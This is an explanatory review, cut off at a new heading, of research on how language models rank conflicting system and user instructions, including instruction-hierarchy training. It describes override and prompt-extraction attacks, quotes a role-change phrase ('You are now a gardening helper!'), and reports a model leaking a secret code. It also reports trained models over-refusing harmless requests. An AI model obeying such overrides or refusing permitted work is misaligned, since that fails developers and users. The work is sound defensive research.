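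The six models followed a single rule in 75% to 91% of answers. When the user's message conflicted with the system message, they followed the system message in an average of 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of answers. GPT-4o followed single rules better than the smaller GPT-4o mini but averaged 40.8% in conflicts, so being good at following instructions did not guarantee that a model would prioritize them correctly. Llama-3.1-70B averaged only 16.4%, compared with 10.1% for the 8B version.

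Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's compliance on the short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 14.2% to 31.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 10.1% to 11.8%. On longer, more detailed prompts, GPT-4o's compliance rose by only about five percentage points.

### Preferences for certain rules and sources

A model's answer in a conflict depends partly on what the two rules are. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user's message, in both orders, and calculated a constraint bias:

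CB = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

R₁ is the share of answers that satisfy only one rule of the pair, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the other. A bias of 0 means the model follows each rule equally often. At 0.5, it follows the preferred rule three times as often as the other, because (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5.

All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and avoiding keywords to using them. They disagreed on length, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoring the short answer and Llama-3.1-8B the long one. When a system prompt rule matches such a preference, the model will appear to obey it even if it gives the system prompt no priority. A fair test therefore has to run each pair of conflicting instructions in both directions. A developer who tests only "plain text in the system prompt, table from the user" can't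 tell whether the model is following the system prompt or just favors plain text.

The models also generally followed the system prompt's rule more often when it concerned language or capitalization than when it set a word or sentence count, which the model has to track as it writes. "NO MARKDOWN" is more like the language and capitalization rules.

The models mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of answers, depending on the model, so a developer can't rely on the answers to reveal it. When GPT-4o did point out the contradiction, it followed the user's rule alone in only 0.7% of cases and neither rule in about half.

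The same researchers then tested whether models respond more to social rank than to message roles. They put both rules in one user message and attributed them to different sources: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. Among answers that satisfied exactly one rule, they measured how often that rule came from the more authoritative source.

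| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social framings influence models more than system and user roles do, perhaps because bosses and experts appear throughout the training text, while system messages appear only late in training. Every social figure in the table is higher than the figure for the system role, but the social figures should be compared with 50%. The researchers varied the order of the rules and which source each came from, so a model that ignored the sources would follow the weightier one half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.4% with the CEO and intern framing, which means it followed the intern about twice as often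 as the CEO. Only the majority framing took all three models above 50%.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's rule in 42.1% of answers on short prompts, compared with 6.8% for a rule in the system message. This confirms that the system role has little effect in this model. It doesn't show that the model prefers the CEO, since it may have followed the intern's rule just as often.

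None of these tests set a customer's appeal to authority or consensus against a rule in the system prompt. The comparison's low scores for the system role are also hard to interpret, because the system's rule always comes first and the user's rule always comes later, next to the task. A model may follow the user because it treats the user as more important or because it follows the most recent instruction.

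### Separating the system role from the wording

Balp-Straffon and colleagues designed their benchmark to allow for this. It has 41 pairs of incompatible rules, among them JSON or plain English, bullets or numbers, numbered sections or flowing prose, and HTML emphasis or no markup. Each pair appears under four conditions:

- A: one rule is in the system prompt, and the user only states the task.
- B: the rule is in the user's message, and there is no system prompt.
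- C: one rule is in the system prompt and the opposite rule is in the user's message.
- D: both rules are in the user's message.

Conditions A and B provide the baseline mentioned earlier, which was at least 94% for every model. In condition C, where the user's message conflicts with the system prompt, the share of answers that followed the system prompt, averaged over many wordings, ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the most compliant model. The models differed very little in their ability to produce the formats, so this range mostly reflects whether they followed the system prompt or the user.

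Condition D is the control. Subtracting it from condition C gives the System Authority Delta, the measure of the system role's effect quoted earlier for several of these models:

SAD = SCR_C(bare) − D_first

SCR_C(bare) is the system compliance rate in condition C when both rules are worded plainly. D_first is the rate at which the model follows the first of the two rules when both are in the user's message.

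Suppose the system prompt says "respond with valid JSON" and the user's message says "explain in plain English". If a model follows the JSON rule in 15 of 100 such conflicts, but in 44 of 100 when both rules are in the user's message and the JSON rule comes first, then SAD = 0.15 − 0.44 = −0.29. The two counts are invented, but −0.29 is Llama-3.1-8B's actual score. Since no rate can be below zero, that score means Llama-3.1-8B followed the first rule at least 29% of the time when both came from the user. Order alone therefore doesn't explain its low compliance, because it followed the same rule less often when the rule was in the system prompt.

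The eight models fall into three groups:

| Group | Model | SAD | Answers that comment on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| System role helps | Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| | gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Almost no effect | Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| | Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| System role hurts | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
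| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Within the Gemma 4 family, the score rises with size, from E2B to E4B to 31B. But the two Llama models score almost the same despite a large difference in size, so size alone doesn't guarantee a higher score. Training is a more likely explanation, and a later section covers the research on it.

In condition C, a message boundary separates the system's rule from the task, while in condition D both rules are next to the task. A model that has learned to do whatever the latest user message asks would score below zero without representing anyone's authority, so a negative score doesn't have to mean that a model has learned to distrust developers.

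Gemma-3-27B often pointed out that its instructions contradicted each other (last column), but it was about as likely to follow one as the other. In a product such as a shop's chat window, customers would learn from such a comment about instructions they have never seen.

The researchers also varied the wording, using five styles for the system's rule and five for the user's, which makes 25 combinations in condition C. Conditions A, B and D have one version each, bringing the total to 28. With 41 pairs, two directions and 50 tasks, that makes 41 × 2 × 50 × 28 = 114,800 prompts per model.

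Declaring the rule locked and above any user input in the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 0.27 compared with the plain wording, but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. User messages written to cancel earlier instructions reduced compliance to 0.02 or lower in both Llama models, but caused no comparable drop in the three models that respect the system role. Emphasis in the system prompt thus does little unless the model already gives that prompt some authority.

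The control condition makes this the best evidence that the role itself matters, but that evidence depends on 41 small checking programs. The researchers revised 19 of them after reading samples of the answers. At least one program was still flawed in the later experiments. The one for "write in present tense" mainly checked for past-tense verbs, so it passed an answer in the future tense.

### Changing the outcome from inside the model

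The same team's probes, which predicted the outcome of conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, also worked on gpt-oss-20b, which respects the system role, and on Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't. The best probes reached 93% accuracy on gpt-oss-20b and 95% on Qwen2.5-7B, 16 and 20 percentage points higher than predictions based only on the type of conflict and its wording.

However, the probes don't show a general switch between following the system prompt and following the user. In the two additional models, a probe trained on one category of rule, such as language, predicted conflicts in other categories hardly better than chance. Three standard ways of fitting a probe also produced very different directions in the activations, though all three separated the outcomes.

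Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried steering, adding such a direction to the activations during generation. Their four test conflicts were JSON versus plain text, bullets versus numbers, past versus present tense, and starting with "Hello" versus "Greetings". Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable answers. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes barely helped.

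The researchers got much better results when they trained one probe per conflict, averaged the four directions, and added the average at the twelfth layer. Compliance rose to 53.0%. None of the four directions did as well alone. At a somewhat lower strength, each gave between 11% and 26% compliance, while the average gave 39.5%. One interpretation is that each probe combines something common to all the conflicts with features of its own pair, and averaging cancels some of those pair-specific features.

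Steering brought compliance to 85% when the system prompt required plain text and the user asked for JSON, but compliance stayed very low when the two formats were swapped. Steering also made answers worse. In one example, the steered model began with "Hello", as the system prompt required, then said it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation of photosynthesis. Steering with one of the other directions produced repetition loops in 98.3% of answers. Some of these still passed the checker, so the researchers counted only usable answers.

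The experiment shows that changing Llama-3.1-8B's internal state is often enough to make it use the system prompt's format even when the user asks for another. It covers only one model, and it tests the steering directions on the same four conflicts used to derive them. An earlier attempt, *Who is in Charge?*, found that steering strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, regardless of the instruction's role, and that even random directions increased compliance. Better compliance after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model has started to prioritize instructions by role.

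Zeng and colleagues intervened more directly. For each attention head, they calculated how much the system's rule and the user's opposing rule contributed to the first token of the answer. Where the user's rule contributed more, they scaled up the value vectors of the system's rule and scaled down those of the user's. On the short prompts from the Control Illusion test, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. The researchers themselves chose which rule took priority by marking the words to strengthen. The result supports the view that the system's rule reaches the model but the user's rule outweighs it.

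### Current models and real customers

These figures are a poor guide to today's leading commercial models. The newest commercial models in the three compliance studies are 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used newer models, but only ones with downloadable weights and at most about 70 billion parameters. Gemma-4-31B's score suggests that newer models can do much better.

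In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's evaluations of how well its models follow the Model Spec, including its rules on conflicting instructions. The shop's developer could not learn from an overall score how often a model follows the user's format instead of the system prompt's. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that its production models did not yet fully follow it.

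The test conflicts are also unlike most real ones. In these experiments, the user demands the exact opposite of the system prompt, usually in the first and only message, and gives no reason. Real customers ask for "a quick overview" or "a table if possible", and a good answer can often satisfy them without breaking the developer's rule. The benchmarks can't give credit for this. Geng and colleagues count an answer that mixes the two rules as following neither. Models may therefore do better with real customers than with these prompts, though implied requests could also cause violations that the tests don't measure.

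The developer can run a small version of the same experiment on the shop's own prompt. In fifty conversations, the system prompt contains "NO MARKDOWN" and the customer asks for a table. In another fifty, the user's message contains both instructions, with "NO MARKDOWN" first. The difference between the two compliance rates estimates how much authority the system role adds. If both rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, so a difference below about 0.20 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 conversations in each group, that threshold falls to about 0.10. To rule out a general tendency toward plain text, the developer should repeat the test with the two instructions exchanged.

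## How models are trained to rank instructions, and where the training falls short

In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, putting a rule in the system prompt made some models more likely to follow it and others less likely. Training probably explains the difference, since a model learns how to rank instructions only through the examples and rewards its makers choose.

### Teaching by example

OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, the intended order of authority among sources of instructions, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They ranked system messages first, then user messages, then text returned by tools, to stop attacks in which text from a user or a web page overrides a model's original instructions.

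"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. For a bot that sells cars, "speak in spanish" is aligned and "You are now a gardening helper!" is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only when it has no other way to proceed.

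To produce training examples with aligned instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", and splits it into parts. The researchers place the parts at different ranks and train the model to give the answer the whole request would have received. In the shop's case, the system message could contain "use plain text" and the user's message "explain how to return a parcel". The target answer would be a plain-text explanation.

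For misaligned instructions, the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. A language model writes system messages with rules such as "never give legal advice", then user messages that try to trick a model into breaking them. The researchers either generate the answer without the user's instruction or generate answers until a second model confirms that one keeps the rule.

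They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in two stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the target a high probability. Raising one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, cuts its contribution from 1.61 to 0.22. The formula treats the role markers as ordinary tokens in x, so the model learns to use them only if they help it predict the target.

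The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r. In the usual version, the scores predict the comparisons through

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of two points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To teach the shop's case this way, the two answers might be a Markdown table that the customer requested and the same information in plain sentences. The comparison teaches the hierarchy only if the rater has read the system message and prefers the plain version. A rater who picks the tidier answer teaches the opposite.

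Training on hierarchy examples improved the model's resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%, compared with a model that had the same training without those examples. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model abandon its safety rules, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Stating the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, helped far less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests, one with innocent questions about the system prompt and one with safe requests that resembled jailbreaks.

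These results don't show how well the training works for format. Wallace and colleagues tested whether models kept secrets and ignored planted commands. One test gave models user instructions that conflicted with the system message and measured how often they refused. An assistant that refused to list delivery options because a customer asked for a table would score well on such a test, even though the shop wants it to list them in plain text.

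### Rewards that a program can check

OpenAI later replaced the human or model judge with short programs. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives three reasons why simply rewarding correct behavior when instructions conflict can fail. The model may break an instruction because it is too hard to follow, not because the model ranked it wrongly. A language model judging the responses may give the wrong reward. The model may also find a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

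Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, designed a training dataset to avoid these problems. They define the correct behavior by narrowing a set of acceptable answers, starting with all possible answers, B₀. For each role in turn, from system to developer to user to tool, let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy that role's instructions. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

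In the shop example, the developer's rule allows only plain-text answers. No plain-text answer can satisfy a customer's request for a Markdown table, so that request leaves the set of allowed answers unchanged. "Keep it under 50 words" narrows the set to short plain-text answers. If a customer asks for both in one message, the formula, read literally, discards both requests because Cᵢ covers everything the role asks for. Applying the formula to each instruction separately keeps the word limit, in line with OpenAI's Model Spec.

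Each task in the dataset has a higher-ranking message, a gap for a lower-ranking one, and a grading program. Many of the rules are about format, such as requiring valid JSON, only ASCII characters, no emoji, or a particular word. The program checks only the higher-ranking rule, so it works whatever text fills the gap. Some tasks combine two to six rules, and others require the model to extract an item and report it in a fixed format.

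During training, a second model without safety restrictions fills the gap with a message meant to make the trained model break the rule. It tests the message and revises it based on the grader's verdict, up to a fixed number of attempts. The trained model then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass more likely. As the trained model improves, the second model has to find harder messages. The researchers mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing, to preserve the trained model's other abilities.

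A refusal would pass many of these graders. For example, "I can't help with that" satisfies a rule against emoji. The dataset therefore includes harmless requests that the attacker rewords to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance to conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. These are some of the individual results:

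| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| System IFEval (IFEval adapted to system prompts) | 92% | 96% |
| Harmless requests from the dataset's own tasks | 79% | 100% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

System IFEval is the closest of these to the shop's problem. Failures there fell from 8 in 100 to 4, a modest gain because GPT-5-Mini already did well. The last row and a similar fall in a user preference score, from 0.46 to 0.40, suggest that the training made ordinary answers slightly less appealing.

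The model trained without the harmless requests scored higher on resisting attacks (95.7% against 94.1%), but lower on over-refusal tests (83.1% against 95.0%) and on helpfulness in safety-related conversations (61.3% against 77.3%). Anyone who tested the models only on conflicting instructions would therefore choose the less useful one.

VerIH, a related dataset, is closer still to formatting. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) uses it to train models to reason about the ranking, with rule-based rewards. According to Guo and colleagues, VerIH takes IFEval's rules as the higher-ranking instructions and generates a lower-ranking instruction that violates them. They object that its rules are harder to follow, its attacks are fixed and weaker, and it is more likely to cause over-refusal. The weaker attacks matter less to the shop, since most of its customers aren't trying to break anything.

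### Marking the rank on every token

In a long prompt, the words "NO MARKDOWN" may be hundreds of tokens from the nearest role marker. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching the role to every token instead.

A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The proposed method adds a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

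input for token m = E_tok[xₘ] + E_seg[hₘ]

Here xₘ is the token and hₘ is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. Every token of "NO MARKDOWN" therefore gets the system numbers when it appears in the system prompt and the user numbers when a customer types it. With four roles and 4,096-number embeddings, this adds only 16,384 numbers to the eight billion in Llama 3 8B.

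The added numbers identify the source but don't rank it. The model learns what they mean during fine-tuning on the same kinds of examples that Wallace and colleagues used. In experiments on such data, the method raised average robustness against several kinds of attack by up to 18.7 percentage points, and robustness against planted instructions by 5 to 25 points. General instruction following stayed level or improved. Over-refusal fell in one of three models, which complied with about 10% more harmless requests, and rose slightly in the other two.

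The method also seems to help most where training data is weak. In a separate test, attackers hid commands in the data that a model was processing. When training included no examples of such attacks, average resistance rose from 50.6% with special marker tokens to 66.4% with the new embeddings. When training did include them, both versions resisted familiar attacks more than 99% of the time, but the embeddings still raised resistance to unfamiliar attacks from 82.9% to 90.3%.

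All these results come from models with 8 or 13 billion parameters and single-turn conversations. A developer who uses a model through an API can't add the embeddings, because the model has to learn them in training.

### Learning a shortcut instead of the role

In most training examples, the system message comes first, contains a certain kind of task, and is followed by a user message that looks like an attack. A model can therefore predict the right answer from any of these features, without using the role markers. Wang and colleagues tested a model with the roles swapped and found that it relied on the kind of task. They also found signs of the same problem in training modelled on the OpenAI recipe.

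They fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on that kind of data and gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They then added a sentence telling it to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message. The model should still refuse when the sentence comes from the user, who has no authority to lift the constraints, but it should refuse less often when the developer lifts them in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. The training had apparently taught the model to disregard the sentence regardless of its source.

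To stop their small Llama model from relying on task type, the researchers added training examples that swapped the contents of the system and user roles. The model then resisted 96% of one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 33%. But it now relied on position, treating text near the very start as privileged and giving later system text about the same weight as the user's. Changing only the numbers that mark each token's position weakened the effect of the key instruction.

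A developer could easily mistake this shortcut for obedience to the system role. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) points out that Geng and colleagues always put the system message first, so their tests could not distinguish the two either.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the template's markers are too weak a signal because models rarely see them during pretraining. To strengthen the signal, they add a gap between the position numbers of the roles. If the last system token has position 100 and the gap is 512, the first user token gets 613 instead of 101. Without the exchanged examples, fine-tuning with this gap raised resistance to the extraction attempts from 33% to 62%. On another set of attacks, resistance rose only from 33% to 37%, and on a third it fell from 90% to 85%. So the gap can help, but it doesn't reliably make the model use roles.

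Training examples that correct one shortcut can leave others in place, and nobody has a complete list of these shortcuts. For example, if "answer in JSON" nearly always appears in system messages during training, a model may learn to obey that phrase no matter who sends it. The model would then seem reliable until a customer sent a format request that resembled a system instruction.

### More ranks than roles

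A model that had learned to rank instructions in general should also be able to follow ranks stated in words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested this with ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. The conflicting instructions are all in the same message, each with a numbered tag, and the prompt explains that the lower number wins. In half the tasks, the model has to write a short program that follows the winning rules for details such as indentation and quotation marks.

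Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, although OpenAI reports more than 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two ranks. The scores are low partly because one broken rule fails the whole task. On the programming tasks, which have six winning rules on average, GPT-5.4 followed all of the style rules 67.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would mean about 94% compliance with each rule. Scores also fell by 7 to 24 points when the tasks went from 6 ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, even though the number of winning rules stayed the same.

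The results also depended on how the ranks were written. A second notation, in which the higher number takes priority, lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the programming tasks by about eight points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by two. For five of six models, changing the numbers by up to three without altering their order reversed the result on 8% to 17% of tasks, so these models were not responding to the order alone.

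More reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 15.5% with none to 60.9% at the highest setting. The shop could test labeling "NO MARKDOWN" as priority 1 and the other rules as priorities 2 to 12, but models don't apply such labels consistently.

### Does the directive change the computation?

A model may break a format rule because it barely processes the system prompt. Usama and Chang (2026) examined this possibility in *The System Prompt Illusion*, using 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 questions under 20 system prompts and compared the activations at every layer with those from the same questions without a system prompt.

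Their measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the activations without the system prompt, and Y holds those with it. Each has one row per token, and each column is shifted so that its average is zero. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA compares the pattern among the tokens and ignores overall scale and rotation. For example, with three tokens and one number per token, activations of (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2) give a CKA of 1 because the second set is twice the first, while (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) give 0.

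The researchers count a layer as altered if its average CKA falls below 0.95. For Qwen2.5-7B, that was 5 of 28 layers, or 18%. These are the averages by type of prompt for the 14 smaller models:

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Only bullet points, no paragraphs | 44.5% |
| Subject area | Physics professor | 26.2% |
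| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Format prompts altered about six times as many layers as safety prompts did. To check that the altered layers matter, Usama and Chang replaced the activations of the five most altered layers with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the answers to programming questions more than replacing the five least altered layers did.

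Even the safety prompts changed the model's activations. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which type of prompt the model had received, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance. So if a model answers in bullets despite "NO MARKDOWN", the directive probably affected the model's computation but did not determine the answer's format.

The share of altered layers is a poor predictor of obedience, though. System prompts altered only 18% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, yet the model followed uncontested rules at least 94% of the time in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests. They altered 64% of layers in Llama-3.1-70B, but in Geng and colleagues' tests, that model followed the system message only 16.4% of the time when a user contradicted it. Usama and Chang did not test conflicts. They also measured activations while the model read the prompt, so their measurements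 would not detect whether a directive's effect fades as the model writes a long answer.

*Who is In Charge?* studies conflicting instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. Its probes could predict from the model's activations whether the answer would follow the system's rule, the user's or neither, with accuracy that rose steeply over the early layers and leveled off around the tenth. The direction they found for conflicts between system and user had almost nothing in common with the directions for conflicts between a CEO and an intern or between a majority and a minority. The model therefore doesn't seem to treat the system role as another kind of authority, which may help explain why it can respond to social rank and still neglect the system message.

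The same study estimated how much each of the two rules, through attention, raised or lowered the score of the first token in a small model's answer. One rule raised the score and the other lowered it in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, and in 16.4% of conflicts between a majority and a minority. The study interprets these opposing effects as the model detecting the conflict. Where they occurred, the system's rule was the one raising the score in only 10.9% of system-user conflicts, while the majority's rule was the one raising it in 71.7% of majority-minority conflicts. (The study's table gives these last two figures as shares of all prompts, but 71.7% can't be part of 16.4%, so they are presumably shares of the cases with opposing effects.)

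### Three places where a reasoning model can fail

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer who can read these steps can look for the point where the model dropped a rule. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides the process into three stages: the model must identify the relevant instructions, resolve the conflict between them, and produce an answer that matches its decision.

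If the shop's assistant replies with a table, its reasoning may not include the plain-text instruction at all, which is a failure of identification. The reasoning may include both instructions but give priority to the customer's, which is a failure of resolution. Or the reasoning may conclude that the reply should be in plain text, but the assistant writes a table anyway, which is a failure of realization.

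Kariyappa and Suh took IHEval's conflicts, including 541 about format and similar rules, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the user's opposing request. A program checked the answers, and a language model assigned each failure to the first stage that had gone wrong. No single stage was to blame for every model:

- Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when the two instructions were close together, and increasingly at identification as the distance grew.
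- Gemma-4-31B failed less often on these rules, but its failures also shifted toward identification in longer conversations.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realization in conflicts about safety. 

In one realization failure, the system message contained a secret code and forbade revealing it. The model noted this in its reasoning, then agreed to rewrite its instructions as pseudocode and included the secret code. These diagnoses are only approximate, because written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes. They are still useful to developers, since stating priorities more clearly is unlikely to help a model that already reaches the right decision.

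Models were much better at recognizing a conflict between instructions than at following the higher-ranking one. In a small experiment, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, and the user's last message asked for the previous answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the system prompt from that request, and never when eight did. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether the answer had broken one, it was right almost every time.

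The proposed fix makes this check a separate task. In one version, a second copy of the model looks for a conflict in the conversation while the first writes its response. If it finds one, the software discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. In the other version, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if it breaks a rule. This version also catches failures of realization, and it cut violations of the format-type rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

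On requests without a conflict, the parallel check raised Gemma-4-31B's median response time by 17%, and the review of the draft raised it by 48%. False alarms depended on the model and the kind of rule. Gemma-4-31B raised almost none, but under format-type rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly reported a conflict in 12% of harmless requests with the parallel check and 14% with the review of the draft. Under safety rules, the figures were 0.4% and 21%.

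## Whether it helps to put the directive first

When Wang and colleagues stopped their small Llama model from relying on the type of task, it began to give special weight to text near the start of the prompt. If commercial models did the same, the shop's developer would be right to open with "NO MARKDOWN". But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's guidance for long prompts recommends putting instructions at the end, and that no controlled comparison supports this advice.

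A model shows a primacy effect if it follows earlier instructions more often, and a recency effect if it follows later ones more often. Experiments have found both effects, and some have found neither.

### Finding a fact and keeping a rule

The best-known evidence on position comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the passage was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, at worst falling below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

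In another test, models had to return the value for a given key in a long list of random identifiers. Two Claude models were nearly perfect, but several others did worst when the key was in the middle of the list. Giving the key both before and after the list made retrieval nearly perfect, presumably because the model could then process the list with the key already in its context. The same change hardly affected the results with Wikipedia passages.

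Obeying a formatting rule is a different task from retrieving a fact. A question about a fact names what the model has to find, and the model needs that fact only once. "How do I return a parcel?" doesn't mention the rule "NO MARKDOWN", but the model has to follow that rule in every line of its answer. A model can also retrieve the rule and still break it, for instance because the user asked for something else. *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024) therefore called it unclear whether the position bias in retrieval affects instruction following.

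A later paper, also called *Lost in the Middle* (2025), trained models to recall lists and linked the recency effect to tasks that depend on recent information. It traced the primacy effect largely to autoregressive design, in which a model generates each item from those before it. A recurrent model with this design recalled the start of a list almost perfectly, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling from any point in the list. Today's chat models are also autoregressive, so they could have a similar bias toward early rules.

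Language models have become better at finding information in long texts since 2023. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five recent models about invented facts placed near the beginning, middle and end of long texts. The models answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. The shop's two-page prompt is far shorter, so a current model that ignores its first line has probably still found it.

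### Twenty rules in one system message

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of position on rules rather than facts. Its benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts that ask for a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry or an internal memo. The system message contains the task and a list of 1 to 20 rules from a pool of 21, and the user's message only names the product. The user therefore never contradicts the rules, so the setup resembles the shop's when a customer doesn't mention format.

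The researchers varied the order of the rules and calculated compliance at each position:

PosCCₚ = (responses in Rₚ that follow the rule at position p) / |Rₚ|

Rₚ is the set of responses to prompts with at least p rules, and |Rₚ| is the number of responses in that set. If 320 of the 400 responses in R₁₉ follow the nineteenth rule in their prompt, PosCC₁₉ is 0.80.

The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models showed a primacy effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral showed a recency effect, although compliance in Claude and Gemini peaked sharply at position 19 and fell abruptly at position 20.

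The formula can produce an apparent primacy effect where none exists, because it scores position 1 on lists of every length but later positions only on longer lists. Suppose a model follows 90% of rules in lists of up to 15 and 80% in longer lists, regardless of position. If all list lengths from 1 to 20 are equally common, the model scores (15 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.80) / 20 = 87.5% at position 1 and 80% at positions 16 to 20, so early rules seem to have a 7.5-point advantage. Nearly all the models did comply less when a prompt had more than 15 rules.

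List length may therefore explain some of the primacy in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek results. It is less likely to explain the recency effect, because longer lists would tend to lower the scores of late rules. Comparing early and late positions within lists of the same length would separate the effect of position from that of length. The drop at position 20 is based on the fewest prompts, and the researchers could only approximately balance which rules appeared there.

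What a rule demanded often mattered a great deal. All seven models passed the test for replying in JSON at least 97% of the time, but they varied widely on an instruction to organize the body into lists using only dashes:

| Model | Position effect | Dash lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Primacy | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Primacy | 97% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Recency | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Recency | 66% |
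| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recency | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | Primacy | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Primacy | 7% |

These rates are averages over all positions. The two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 all did better with early rules, but their rates are at opposite ends of the table, so a model's position effect is a poor predictor of whether it will follow a particular formatting rule.

The scoring also affects these figures. For lists, the checker passed any answer in which at least half the lines began with a dash. A short list surrounded by a greeting and several paragraphs would fail, and so would a list with asterisks as bullets. For JSON, the checker gave partial credit for minor syntax errors, so some answers that passed might still break a program that reads them.

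### When two rules contradict each other

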